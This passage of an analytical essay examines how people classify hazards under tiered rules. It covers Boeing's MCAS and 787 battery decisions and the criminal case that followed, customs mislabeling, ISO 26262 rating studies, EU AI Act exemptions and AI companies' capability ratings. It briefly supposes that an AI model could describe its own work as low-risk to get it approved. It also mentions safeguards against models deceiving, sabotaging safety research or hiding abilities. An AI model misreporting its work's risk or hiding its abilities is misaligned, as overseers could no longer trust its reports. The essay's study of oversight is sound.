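The act's limit on delegating critical features addresses the cause more directly. If the failure of an airliner feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, alone or together with other failures, the FAA must review and validate the underlying assumptions about human factors before it delegates the finding of compliance or the review of the SSA. The FAA can make an exception for routine tasks.

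MCAS would have fallen under this limit, because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as hazardous in the operational envelope. The FAA would then have had to examine the assumption about pilots before delegating the work. But if a manufacturer classes a similar function as major everywhere because it assumes the crew will respond quickly, whether the limit applies depends on how the FAA reads "could". If the FAA considers what the failure would do with no response from the crew, the function is covered. If it starts from the manufacturer's class, the function may escape the check because of the assumption about the crew, which is the assumption that most needs checking.

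The act also required the FAA to convene a panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA, the panel's 24 experts came from NASA, labor unions, airlines, manufacturers, universities and elsewhere, and began work in February 2023. In its February 2024 report, the panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing still employs the unit's representatives, and the panel thought some opportunities remained, particularly in setting salaries and in the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first.

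Later that year, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty handling allegations of undue pressure within Boeing's manufacturing operations. It made 16 recommendations to improve the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production. Of the 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit of certification and delegation, two remain open. One is to update the changed product rule. The other is to improve procedures, including formal records of approvals, in the FAA group that had agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual.

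### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but Boeing never lost its ODA as a whole. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one newly built aircraft is safe to operate. Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* points out that issuing one is separate from approving a design, and hazard classes belong to the design.

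The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and from 20 July it let Boeing issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

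Alternating weeks was a reasonable test, and it gave better evidence about delegation than regulators usually have. But the certificate comes at the end of production, after most of what determines an aircraft's quality has happened, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks. The result supports letting Boeing sign off finished aircraft, but it gives little guidance on whether Boeing should judge how bad a failure would be, because there is no finished product to inspect and the answer may depend on an assumption about pilots.

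The FAA appears to have kept more of the design review for itself. It approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. In its statement on the approval, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, SSAs, human factors and crew alerting. It had known too little about these areas on the first MAX. The statement's wording does not rule out that Boeing's representatives also did much of the work.

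## Error or evasion: telling a wrong class from a convenient one

Classifying unwanted MCAS activation as "major" saved Boeing work, because a stricter class would have required more analysis and perhaps a different design. That makes it a *convenient down-classification*, one that saves work or money for the people who make it, whether or not that is their reason for making it.

In an *honest mistake*, assessors choose the wrong class for reasons unrelated to how burdensome its checks are, such as a flaw in the official guidance. In a *bent judgement*, they believe the class is right, but partly because they want it to be. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and people are usually unaware of it. In a *deception*, the assessors know that the class is too low, or that the regulator is relying on something false, and do not correct it.

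| | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The assessors make the same assumption when it costs them money, and reopen the class when a test contradicts it | Nearly all their errors save work |
| Bent judgement | They accept welcome results quickly and explain unwelcome ones away | They examine both kinds of result equally hard |
| Deception | They tell different people different things, or hold back a fact they know the regulator needs | They put the damaging fact where the regulator will see it |

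An honest mistake is hard to tell from a biased judgement, because the assessors would sincerely give the same explanation for either. Bias is easier to detect across many decisions than in one. Suppose a company classes several hundred failure conditions and an outside panel later finds 20 of them wrong. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 18 or more being too low would be about 1 in 5,000. Such a result would be strong evidence that something was pushing the classes down, but it would not show whether anyone knew this was happening.

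The MCAS case does not provide a representative sample of hazard classifications. Investigators studied this one function because it had contributed to two crashes, and a hazard class set too high would not have done that. The classification errors they found were therefore likely to be ones that had reduced the safety work required.

### The case for an honest mistake

Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them, so it did not invent them to get MCAS approved. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in his covering letter that the standards for pilot response had served the industry well for decades. He put the worldwide record at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. An engineer could reasonably have taken a record like that as support for the guidance.

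Hart's team found that Boeing and the FAA followed the changed product rule. This is evidence that Boeing did not rig the choice of requirements, but it is weak evidence about the hazard class, because the rule does not determine how severe a failure is.

Hart warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, writing that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Both statements could be true even if no one acted in bad faith. Hart also asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing what could go wrong as MCAS grew from "a relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one.

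In a 2012 simulator run, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. This is the hardest fact to explain as an honest mistake, because people who had made one should have reopened the question when they saw the result. Boeing instead kept the hazard class and continued to repeat the result in internal documents.

Those documents are also evidence against deception, since people who wanted to hide a result would be unlikely to keep copying it into papers for their colleagues. Recording the result and carrying on looks most like biased judgement, but habit would look much the same, because engineers often copy text from one revision to the next without rethinking it.

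### A million dollars per aircraft

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid simulator training. According to the House committee, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines in December 2011 that required a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

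Koenig (2022), in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, puts the figure at "up to" $1 million per aircraft. The committee's "at least" is probably more reliable because it cites a letter from Southwest.

The discount depended on training, not on the hazard class, but the training decision and the class both assumed that ordinary crews would correct an unwanted activation at once. A conclusion by Boeing that crews needed practice to do this would have undermined both the "major" classification and the case for computer-based training. An engineer who doubted that crews would respond within four seconds was therefore also questioning a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps without knowing it.

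In at least one case, the goal of avoiding simulator training counted against a safety feature. In 2013, a Boeing engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. The 787 already had one. According to the House committee, managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it could have jeopardized the training goal.

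The committee collected other signs of pressure:

- In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the work of retesting the aircraft's electronics after changes. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours of work on its engineering simulator.
- Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The program's former general manager called it an "excitement generator" and said that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day".
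- After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

These facts establish a motive, but every aircraft program has a budget and a deadline. The clock counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight, neither of which involved choosing a hazard class. The general manager also said that the team wanted to be thorough. None of this shows that anyone chose the major class to protect the Southwest contract. But people whose judgement was swayed by such pressure would rarely leave a record of it, because they would not know it was happening.

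### What the House committee called concealment

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". One of its strongest examples is the AOA DISAGREE alert, which did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing learned of the fault in August 2017. A year later, it gave Lion Air a flight manual that explained how the alert was supposed to work but did not mention the fault. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The committee concluded that Boeing had "knowingly deceived" the pilots and the airline.

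The manual was misleading, and some people at Boeing knew that the alert did not work. It is less clear whether the people who issued the manual knew. In a large company, one employee can contradict a fact that another knows without either intending to deceive anyone. Boeing is still responsible for the result, but this possibility makes deception harder to prove from the company's records alone.

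The committee was more careful about the MCAS redesign and Boeing's request, hours later, to leave the system out of the flight crew manual, writing that it was "unclear if these actions were coordinated". It also acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to give the FAA the ten-second result, though it considered the failure inexcusable.

### What the criminal case charged

The Justice Department's *Criminal Information* (2021) charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that from about November 2016 to December 2018 the company dishonestly interfered with the work of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, including its decision on pilot training. It did not accuse Boeing of deception about the hazard class.

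The evaluation group has different staff and managers from the part of the FAA that decides whether an aircraft meets the safety standards. It compares a new aircraft with its predecessor and sets the level of training that pilots need to move between them, from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. Boeing wanted Level B, which avoids the full-flight simulator usually used at Level D.

In its January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted the facts behind the charge. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the evaluation group that MCAS could activate only in a tight turn at high speed. Boeing then extended the system's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the evaluation group. In August 2016, the group provisionally chose Level B, still believing the old description.

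On 15 November 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots saw what he took to be MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a fellow pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The second pilot replied that "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". According to the agreement, a senior engineer confirmed MCAS's wider operating range at about that time. Boeing admitted that the two pilots still kept the information from the evaluation group. In January 2017, the first pilot reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report because it was "way outside the normal operating envelope".

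Boeing had used much the same words in March 2016, when it first asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. If the pilot did not yet know about the expansion, the earlier statement was an honest mistake. The January statement was a deception, on the facts that Boeing admitted. A reviewer who read only the two emails could not have told them apart, because the difference was in what the sender knew, which investigators learned from a private chat.

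The case is poor evidence that Boeing deceived anyone about the hazard class. Boeing had classed MCAS failures by 2012, four years before the alleged conspiracy began. The Justice Department accepted that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness staff about MCAS's expansion, and found that the misconduct was neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management".

But the alleged deception did affect the hazard class indirectly. Boeing's "major" classification assumed that pilots would respond correctly, and removing MCAS from the manuals made it harder for them to do so. At both Boeing and the FAA, one group judged how bad a failure would be and another decided what pilots would learn. The first group could therefore accept an assumption about pilots while the second made it less true.

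### Five years in court

In the 2021 agreement, the Justice Department promised not to prosecute for three years if Boeing improved its controls against fraud. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion:

- a criminal fine of $243.6 million;
- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, less what it had already paid them;
- $500 million to the families of those who died.

Prosecutors then charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737. According to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the indictment contained two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Only the wire fraud counts went to the jury, which acquitted Forkner of all four on 23 March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

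Koenig reports that the defense called Forkner a scapegoat and said Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. His defense lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, add in their slides *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022) that the FAA already knew. The Justice Department also says that the FAA's airworthiness staff knew, but it does not say that the evaluation group did.

The acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not convince a jury that Forkner committed wire fraud; someone could still have misled the FAA. But the verdict is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admission, which described the conduct of two employees and accepted that the facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. A company may have good commercial reasons to sign such a statement whether or not a jury would agree with it, while a person facing prison has more reason to fight the charge. Boeing pleaded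 not guilty when it eventually appeared in court in January 2023.

The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a lawyer for the victims' families argues that the incident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. The government declared a breach in May 2024, but on the ground that Boeing had failed to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud.

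Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. The court rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024, according to the Justice Department's public case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. On 29 May 2025, Boeing and the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked the court to dismiss the charge. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing.

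Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes O'Connor as writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but he wrote that he had no authority to reject it.

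The families appealed, and three Fifth Circuit judges ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges found that the government had not violated the families' rights as crime victims, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was right. In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported in May that the court had refused.

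The case ended without a conviction. Although prosecutors had the private messages of the people involved and a signed admission from the company, they feared losing at trial. Proving that someone deceived the FAA about the hazard class would probably have been even harder, because choosing a class is a judgement, and the people who make it can point to guidance that supports it.

### When does a low class pay?

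Economists often treat rule-breaking as a decision about costs and benefits. Gary Becker set out this approach in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which models offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the likely punishment. In its simplest form, which ignores attitudes to risk, a company gains from a lower class when:

S > p × F

S is the saving, p is the chance of being caught, and F is everything the company loses if that happens, including the cost of redoing the work.

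The Boeing agreement supplies real figures for S and F, though they concern training. The Justice Department put Boeing's saving at $243.6 million, using the company's own estimate of what simulator training would have cost. It did not estimate what the major class saved. If F is the whole settlement of $2,513.6 million and the chance of being caught is 5 percent, an invented figure, the expected loss is:

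0.05 × $2,513.6 million ≈ $126 million

That is about half the saving, so the lower class pays. Changing one or two of the figures can reverse the answer:

| Case | S ($ million) | p | F ($ million) | p × F ($ million) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 243.6 | 5% | 2,513.6 | 126 | Yes |
| Better detection | 243.6 | 20% | 2,513.6 | 503 | No |
| Better detection, but only the fine | 243.6 | 20% | 243.6 | 49 | Yes |
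| Smaller saving | 20 | 5% | 2,513.6 | 126 | No |

The fine was a weak deterrent by itself because it only equaled the saving. Prosecutors applied sentencing guidelines that allowed a fine of one to two times the saving, and they chose the minimum. When the fine equals the saving, a company comes out ahead on average unless it is certain to be caught. Doubling the fine lowers the break-even chance of being caught to 50 percent, and the full settlement, at about ten times the saving, lowers it to about 9.7 percent.

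Even the full settlement leaves out Boeing's own losses from the grounding, so Boeing's true F was higher. But most of these costs arose because two aircraft crashed. A company that underrates a hazard just as badly may pay nothing if the low class never contributes to an accident.

### Where the model breaks down

The model treats p as a single number, but a penalty for deception requires several things to happen. Suppose that there is a 50 percent chance that a failure draws investigators' attention, a 40 percent chance that they then trace it to the class, and a 25 percent chance that they can prove intent:

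0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 percent

If nobody had to prove intent, the chance would rise to 20 percent, and the loss needed to outweigh a saving of $243.6 million would fall from about $4.9 billion to $1.2 billion. These percentages are invented, but the penalty has to be much larger to have the same effect if intent is hard to prove.

Raising the penalty for misclassification creates a problem when nobody knows the true class. Engineers can disagree in good faith about whether a failure is major or hazardous. If they expect severe punishment whenever a later panel disagrees with them, they have a reason to class everything as catastrophic. The strictest tier would then fill up with harmless items, leaving reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

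Bent judgement is a bigger problem for the model because it involves no calculation. People who sincerely believe a class is right do not expect to be caught, so a larger fine may not change their minds. The saving can still influence them by affecting which arguments they welcome and which they question. Reducing S, for example by planning for the stricter design from the start, may therefore help where raising F does not. A large penalty might still lead a company's leaders to set up independent checks on their staff's optimism.

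The people who choose a class may also stand to gain or lose different things than the company does. In December 2014, one of the technical pilots wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders" for costing it tens of millions of dollars. Disappointing the company would have had immediate, personal consequences for him, while any penalty for misleading the regulator was distant and might fall on someone else. The general manager and the chief project engineer of the MAX program had both moved to other jobs at Boeing before the first crash, and Boeing was fined more than two years after the crash.

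### Safeguards that do not require proof of intent

From the available evidence, the "major" classification seems to have begun with flawed guidance and survived contrary results partly because people wanted it to. A reasonable person could give more weight to honest error. The evidence of deception is strongest for the training decision, where Boeing admitted it. But the aircraft could fail in the same way whichever explanation is right, and a check that waits for investigators to decide will come too late.

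A safeguard can rely on facts that a reviewer can establish without knowing anyone's motives. For MCAS, a reviewer could have asked whether the people choosing the hazard class benefited from a lower one, whether the class assumed that pilots would respond quickly, whether a test had contradicted that assumption, and whether the function had changed since the last analysis. By the end of March 2016, the answer to all four questions was yes. Together, these answers would have justified a new assessment by someone with nothing to gain from the result.

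The response should also be mild enough to use often. Reviewers will hesitate to reopen a class if doing so amounts to an accusation of fraud, and engineers will defend themselves. But a reviewer can ask for it on modest evidence if it means only that another team repeats the analysis, as with re-checking a random sample. Honest assessors will then sometimes lose time over classes that were right, and the safeguard has to keep that delay short enough for people to accept.

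Engineers can correct a design without settling what anyone intended, as they did with the MAX. The FAA approved the corrected aircraft and lifted its grounding order two months before the Justice Department filed its charge, and the dispute over that charge lasted more than five years.

Punishing deception is still useful because reviewers depend on the facts they receive, and a proposer that hides a test result can defeat a fresh assessment as easily as the original one. But the threat of punishment works best as a backup to routine checks. Routine checks matter even more for AI outputs, because a model trained to get its work approved might learn to describe that work as low-risk without anything resembling a plan to deceive. If operators had to prove such a plan before raising the output's hazard class, the output would get through before they had settled the question of intent.

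## Whether other tiered rules show the same drift

To show that tiered rules tend to make people classify hazards in lighter tiers, we need cases that weren't chosen because something went wrong, as MCAS was, and a measure of whether people choose lower classes more often when higher ones are more burdensome. Customs records come closest to meeting both requirements. The evidence from aircraft, cars and AI is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite.

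### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model failed, and regulators grounded the fleet.

According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed battery venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. Both classifications were reasonable, but Boeing wrongly concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire. It therefore designed the overcharge protections to meet the ceiling for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour. It treated a short circuit inside a cell as a cause of venting without fire, for which the ceiling is 100 times higher. In Boston, a short circuit in one cell overheated it, the heat spread to the other seven, and the battery burned.

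Boeing relied mainly on a single test from November 2006, in which the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell. Smoke came out and the neighboring cells warmed up, but they did not vent. The test used a preproduction battery at a typical in-flight temperature, and its case was not electrically grounded as it would be on the aircraft. After the fires, the NTSB worked with the testing company UL, and Japan's accident investigators ran their own nail tests:

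| Test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the overheating spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |

Five tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding, but they suggest that GS Yuasa's result was genuine and held only under mild conditions. The battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS when it simulated the stabilizer movement without the stick shaker and the other warnings.

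Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. GS Yuasa had derived the underlying failure rate from about 14,000 similar industrial cells, none of which had failed. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether those cells worked under comparable conditions. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures by then was:

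52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures were independent, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Two earlier incidents had been warnings. In November 2006, the month of the nail test, a development battery caught fire while charging at a supplier's building. The suspected cause was a short circuit inside one cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other. In 2009, another test battery vented, most likely after an internal short circuit, but the overheating stayed in one cell. A Boeing representative later cited this as evidence that overheating would not spread between cells. The NTSB rejected that argument because the test had not been designed to examine whether it would.

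The FAA separately classified the battery as a redundant system and therefore not a critical component, so its automated process for choosing which suppliers to evaluate passed over GS Yuasa. Boeing had classed a battery fire as catastrophic, but that did not affect the FAA's selection. The FAA did not audit the factory until after the fires. NTSB investigators who visited it found that its final inspection could not reliably detect defects that might cause a short circuit.

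The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the incident to failures at both Boeing and the FAA. But in March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team, reviewing their own organizations' work, concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level".

The battery is a good second example of an untested assumption that lowered the safety requirements and went uncorrected through several reviews. It is weaker evidence of a general pattern because it involves the same manufacturer and regulator as MCAS and was also discovered through failure. The NTSB did not find that cost had led Boeing to the assumption.

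### Customs codes and the price of a category

Customs officers charge import tax according to a product's value and category, both of which the importer declares. An importer can save money by falsely declaring goods in a category with a lower tax, such as declaring frozen chicken as turkey. If the tax were 40 percent on chicken and 20 percent on turkey, the false label would save $20,000 on a $100,000 shipment, but it would save nothing if the two rates were the same.

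In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2001) looked for this behavior in trade between Hong Kong and China. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, and treated the shortfall in China's figures as a measure of evasion. The data came from 1998, according to an NBER summary of the same title.

The journal version, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), reports that evasion rose by about 3 percent for each percentage point of tax. Compounded over a ten-point difference, that is about a third more evasion. This does not prove that importers mislabeled anything, because they could also have understated the value of correctly labeled goods. Two other results point to mislabeling:

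- The shortfall for a product was larger when the tax on closely related products was lower. An importer who only understates a price has no reason to care about the tax on a neighboring category.
- This effect was stronger when Fisman and Wei counted quantities instead of values. Understating a price does not change the number of crates, but relabeling moves whole crates from one category to another.

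Evasion rose much more steeply once the tax passed the median rate of 34 percent, so importers may tolerate a moderate tax before they look for a category with a lower rate.

This method cannot show that any particular declaration was false. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as shipping costs or coding errors. But honest errors would be unlikely to follow the tax on similar products so closely. This pattern is much better evidence than a collection of scandals because it comes from ordinary trade in many products, not from shipments selected because something had gone wrong.

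Mengistu and Molla (2023), in *Tax evasion and missing imports*, found a similar pattern in Ethiopia, including the mislabeling of highly taxed goods as comparable goods with lower taxes. But evasion followed the tax rate importers actually paid, not the rate set in law. If safety classes work the same way, the temptation to choose a low class depends on how much work a stricter one causes in practice, and people have little reason to avoid a demanding tier that nobody enforces.

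The comparison with safety is limited because a hazard class is a forecast about something that may never happen, and an engineer can get it wrong without lying. An importer usually knows whether a crate holds chicken or turkey, and an inspector can open it. Most tariff misclassification is probably deliberate, so it fits the simple model in which people weigh a saving against the risk of being caught. The customs studies therefore support the idea that burdens influence how people classify things, but they cannot show how strongly the burden of stricter checks sways engineers. They may even understate the problem, since a wrong hazard class is harder to expose than a mislabeled crate.

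### How far engineers agree about cars

For cost to sway an honest engineer, there has to be more than one defensible answer. Research on cars gives some idea of how wide the range can be. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. They give each hazardous event three ratings:

| Rating | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad are the injuries? | S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
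| Exposure | How often does the situation arise? | E1 (less than once a year for most drivers) to E4 (almost every drive) |
| Controllability | Can the driver or others avoid the harm? | C1 (at least 99 percent can), C2 (at least 90 percent) or C3 (fewer) |

Together, the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the equivalent of a hazard class. The standard uses a lookup table, but the result is the same as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM, for "quality management", which carries no requirements under the standard. (Each rating also has a zero, for cases such as no injuries.)

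Controllability is a form of response credit, and exposure works like exposure credit. For a potentially fatal failure in a situation that arises on almost every drive, the level is D if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm and B if 99 percent could. Under this scale, engineers must state how many people they expect to cope, which Boeing did not have to do for MCAS, but they do not have to test the figure.

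In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked 12 experts to rate two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The experts worked in three groups of four, in four 25-minute rounds. Some changed groups after the first and third rounds. For the last two rounds, every group received written rules for rating severity and controllability.

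| Round | Rules? | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Still no agreement | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought the collision needed no special safety work under the standard, while the other two chose its second-strictest level.

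The rules helped less than the last result suggests. One group still rated the severity of the unexpected braking higher than the other two did, and differences in the other ratings canceled this out. The groups had also discussed the same two events four times by then, so they might have converged without the rules. Exposure ratings varied, although the researchers had expected everyone to choose E4 and had provided no rules for rating exposure.

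This was a small study of an unusual vehicle, and the participants had less information than they would have on a real project. It measured disagreement, not a drift toward low classes. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry "is always driven towards lower ASIL values" by development costs, but they did not measure this. Disagreement still leaves room for cost to affect the rating. If honest groups arrive at A, B and C, a manager who prefers A can end the discussion when a group reaches it, without anyone falsifying anything.

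Engineers can agree much more closely. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from real car projects. After training on the definitions and on difficult examples, two engineers independently reviewed each assessment and agreed on about 90 percent. Their task was easier, since every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and they were reviewing existing assessments rather than writing new ones. Shared training probably helped too, but people trained on the same assumptions can make the same mistake, as Boeing and the FAA did about pilots' reaction times.

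The same researchers tested nine AI models on 1,000 of these assessments. The best score for assigning the safety level was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. The models wrongly gave QM to 14.9 percent of the cases that belonged in levels A to C, and to 41 percent when asked to write out their reasoning first. For level C, the strictest in the data, the error rate rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent.

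The models had no development budget to protect, so a classifier can send serious hazards to the lightest tier, QM, without any motive. The large share of QM cases in the data may have biased them toward it. They also made mistakes toward stricter tiers. One model underestimated a driver's chance of avoiding a pedestrian and chose D when the experts had chosen B. Wu and colleagues identify controllability, the counterpart of Boeing's judgement about pilots, as a main source of error.

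### Declaring a system not high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those for sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring. Under Article 6(3), a provider, the company responsible for a system, can declare that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

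- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

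Software that only copies job applications into a standard table could probably qualify for the exemption, but software that scores applicants from their personal data probably could not, because scoring is likely to count as profiling. A tool that highlights the "relevant" parts of each application is harder to classify. The provider can call the highlighting preparatory, but a recruiter who reads only the highlighted parts has let the software make much of the decision.

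The last three conditions assume that a person does the important thinking before or after the system acts, so they resemble response credit and have the same weakness if that person is hurried or trusts the system too much.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would limit the exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A provider could not exempt a system that belongs to a larger one, including a group of AI agents, if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. This would make it harder to split a risky system into parts that each look harmless. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that human intervention does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. The draft is not binding,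 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of a wider simplification of the act. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports that lawmakers kept the duty but reduced the information providers must enter. Keeping it was the better choice, because a register shows officials which systems to sample, while documents in a provider's own files are useful mainly to an authority that already suspects something.

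The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Until then, providers have less reason to claim an exemption, so it is too early to tell whether they will overuse the one in Article 6(3). The incentive resembles the one in the customs studies, but here the category depends on a judgement about influence and risk.

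### AI companies that rate their own models

Several AI companies sort whole models by how dangerous their abilities could be, and a higher rating triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both assigned these ratings to their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), and the company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer made the final decision.

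AI developers have sometimes chosen the stricter tier when they were unsure which one applied. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which include measures against helping people make biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

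These decisions show that companies that choose their own class don't always choose a low one. Both companies applied the stricter rating until they could justify the lighter one. Boeing did the opposite with MCAS when it kept the existing class after the ten-second simulator result.

But two cases are too few to show how often companies round up, and these companies may have given up little by doing so. Anthropic said its new restrictions on answers would affect only a narrow set of topics. A company that has already built the safeguards loses less by applying them, and it may gain a reputation for caution. The customs results suggest that companies would resist a higher rating more if it delayed a release or kept paying customers away.

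OpenAI accepted some of those drawbacks in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company also treated the model as High in biology but found that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full developer access and did not open the model to unrestricted use for high-risk cybersecurity work.

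The dispute that followed was about what the High rating required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a breach could lead to fines.

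OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

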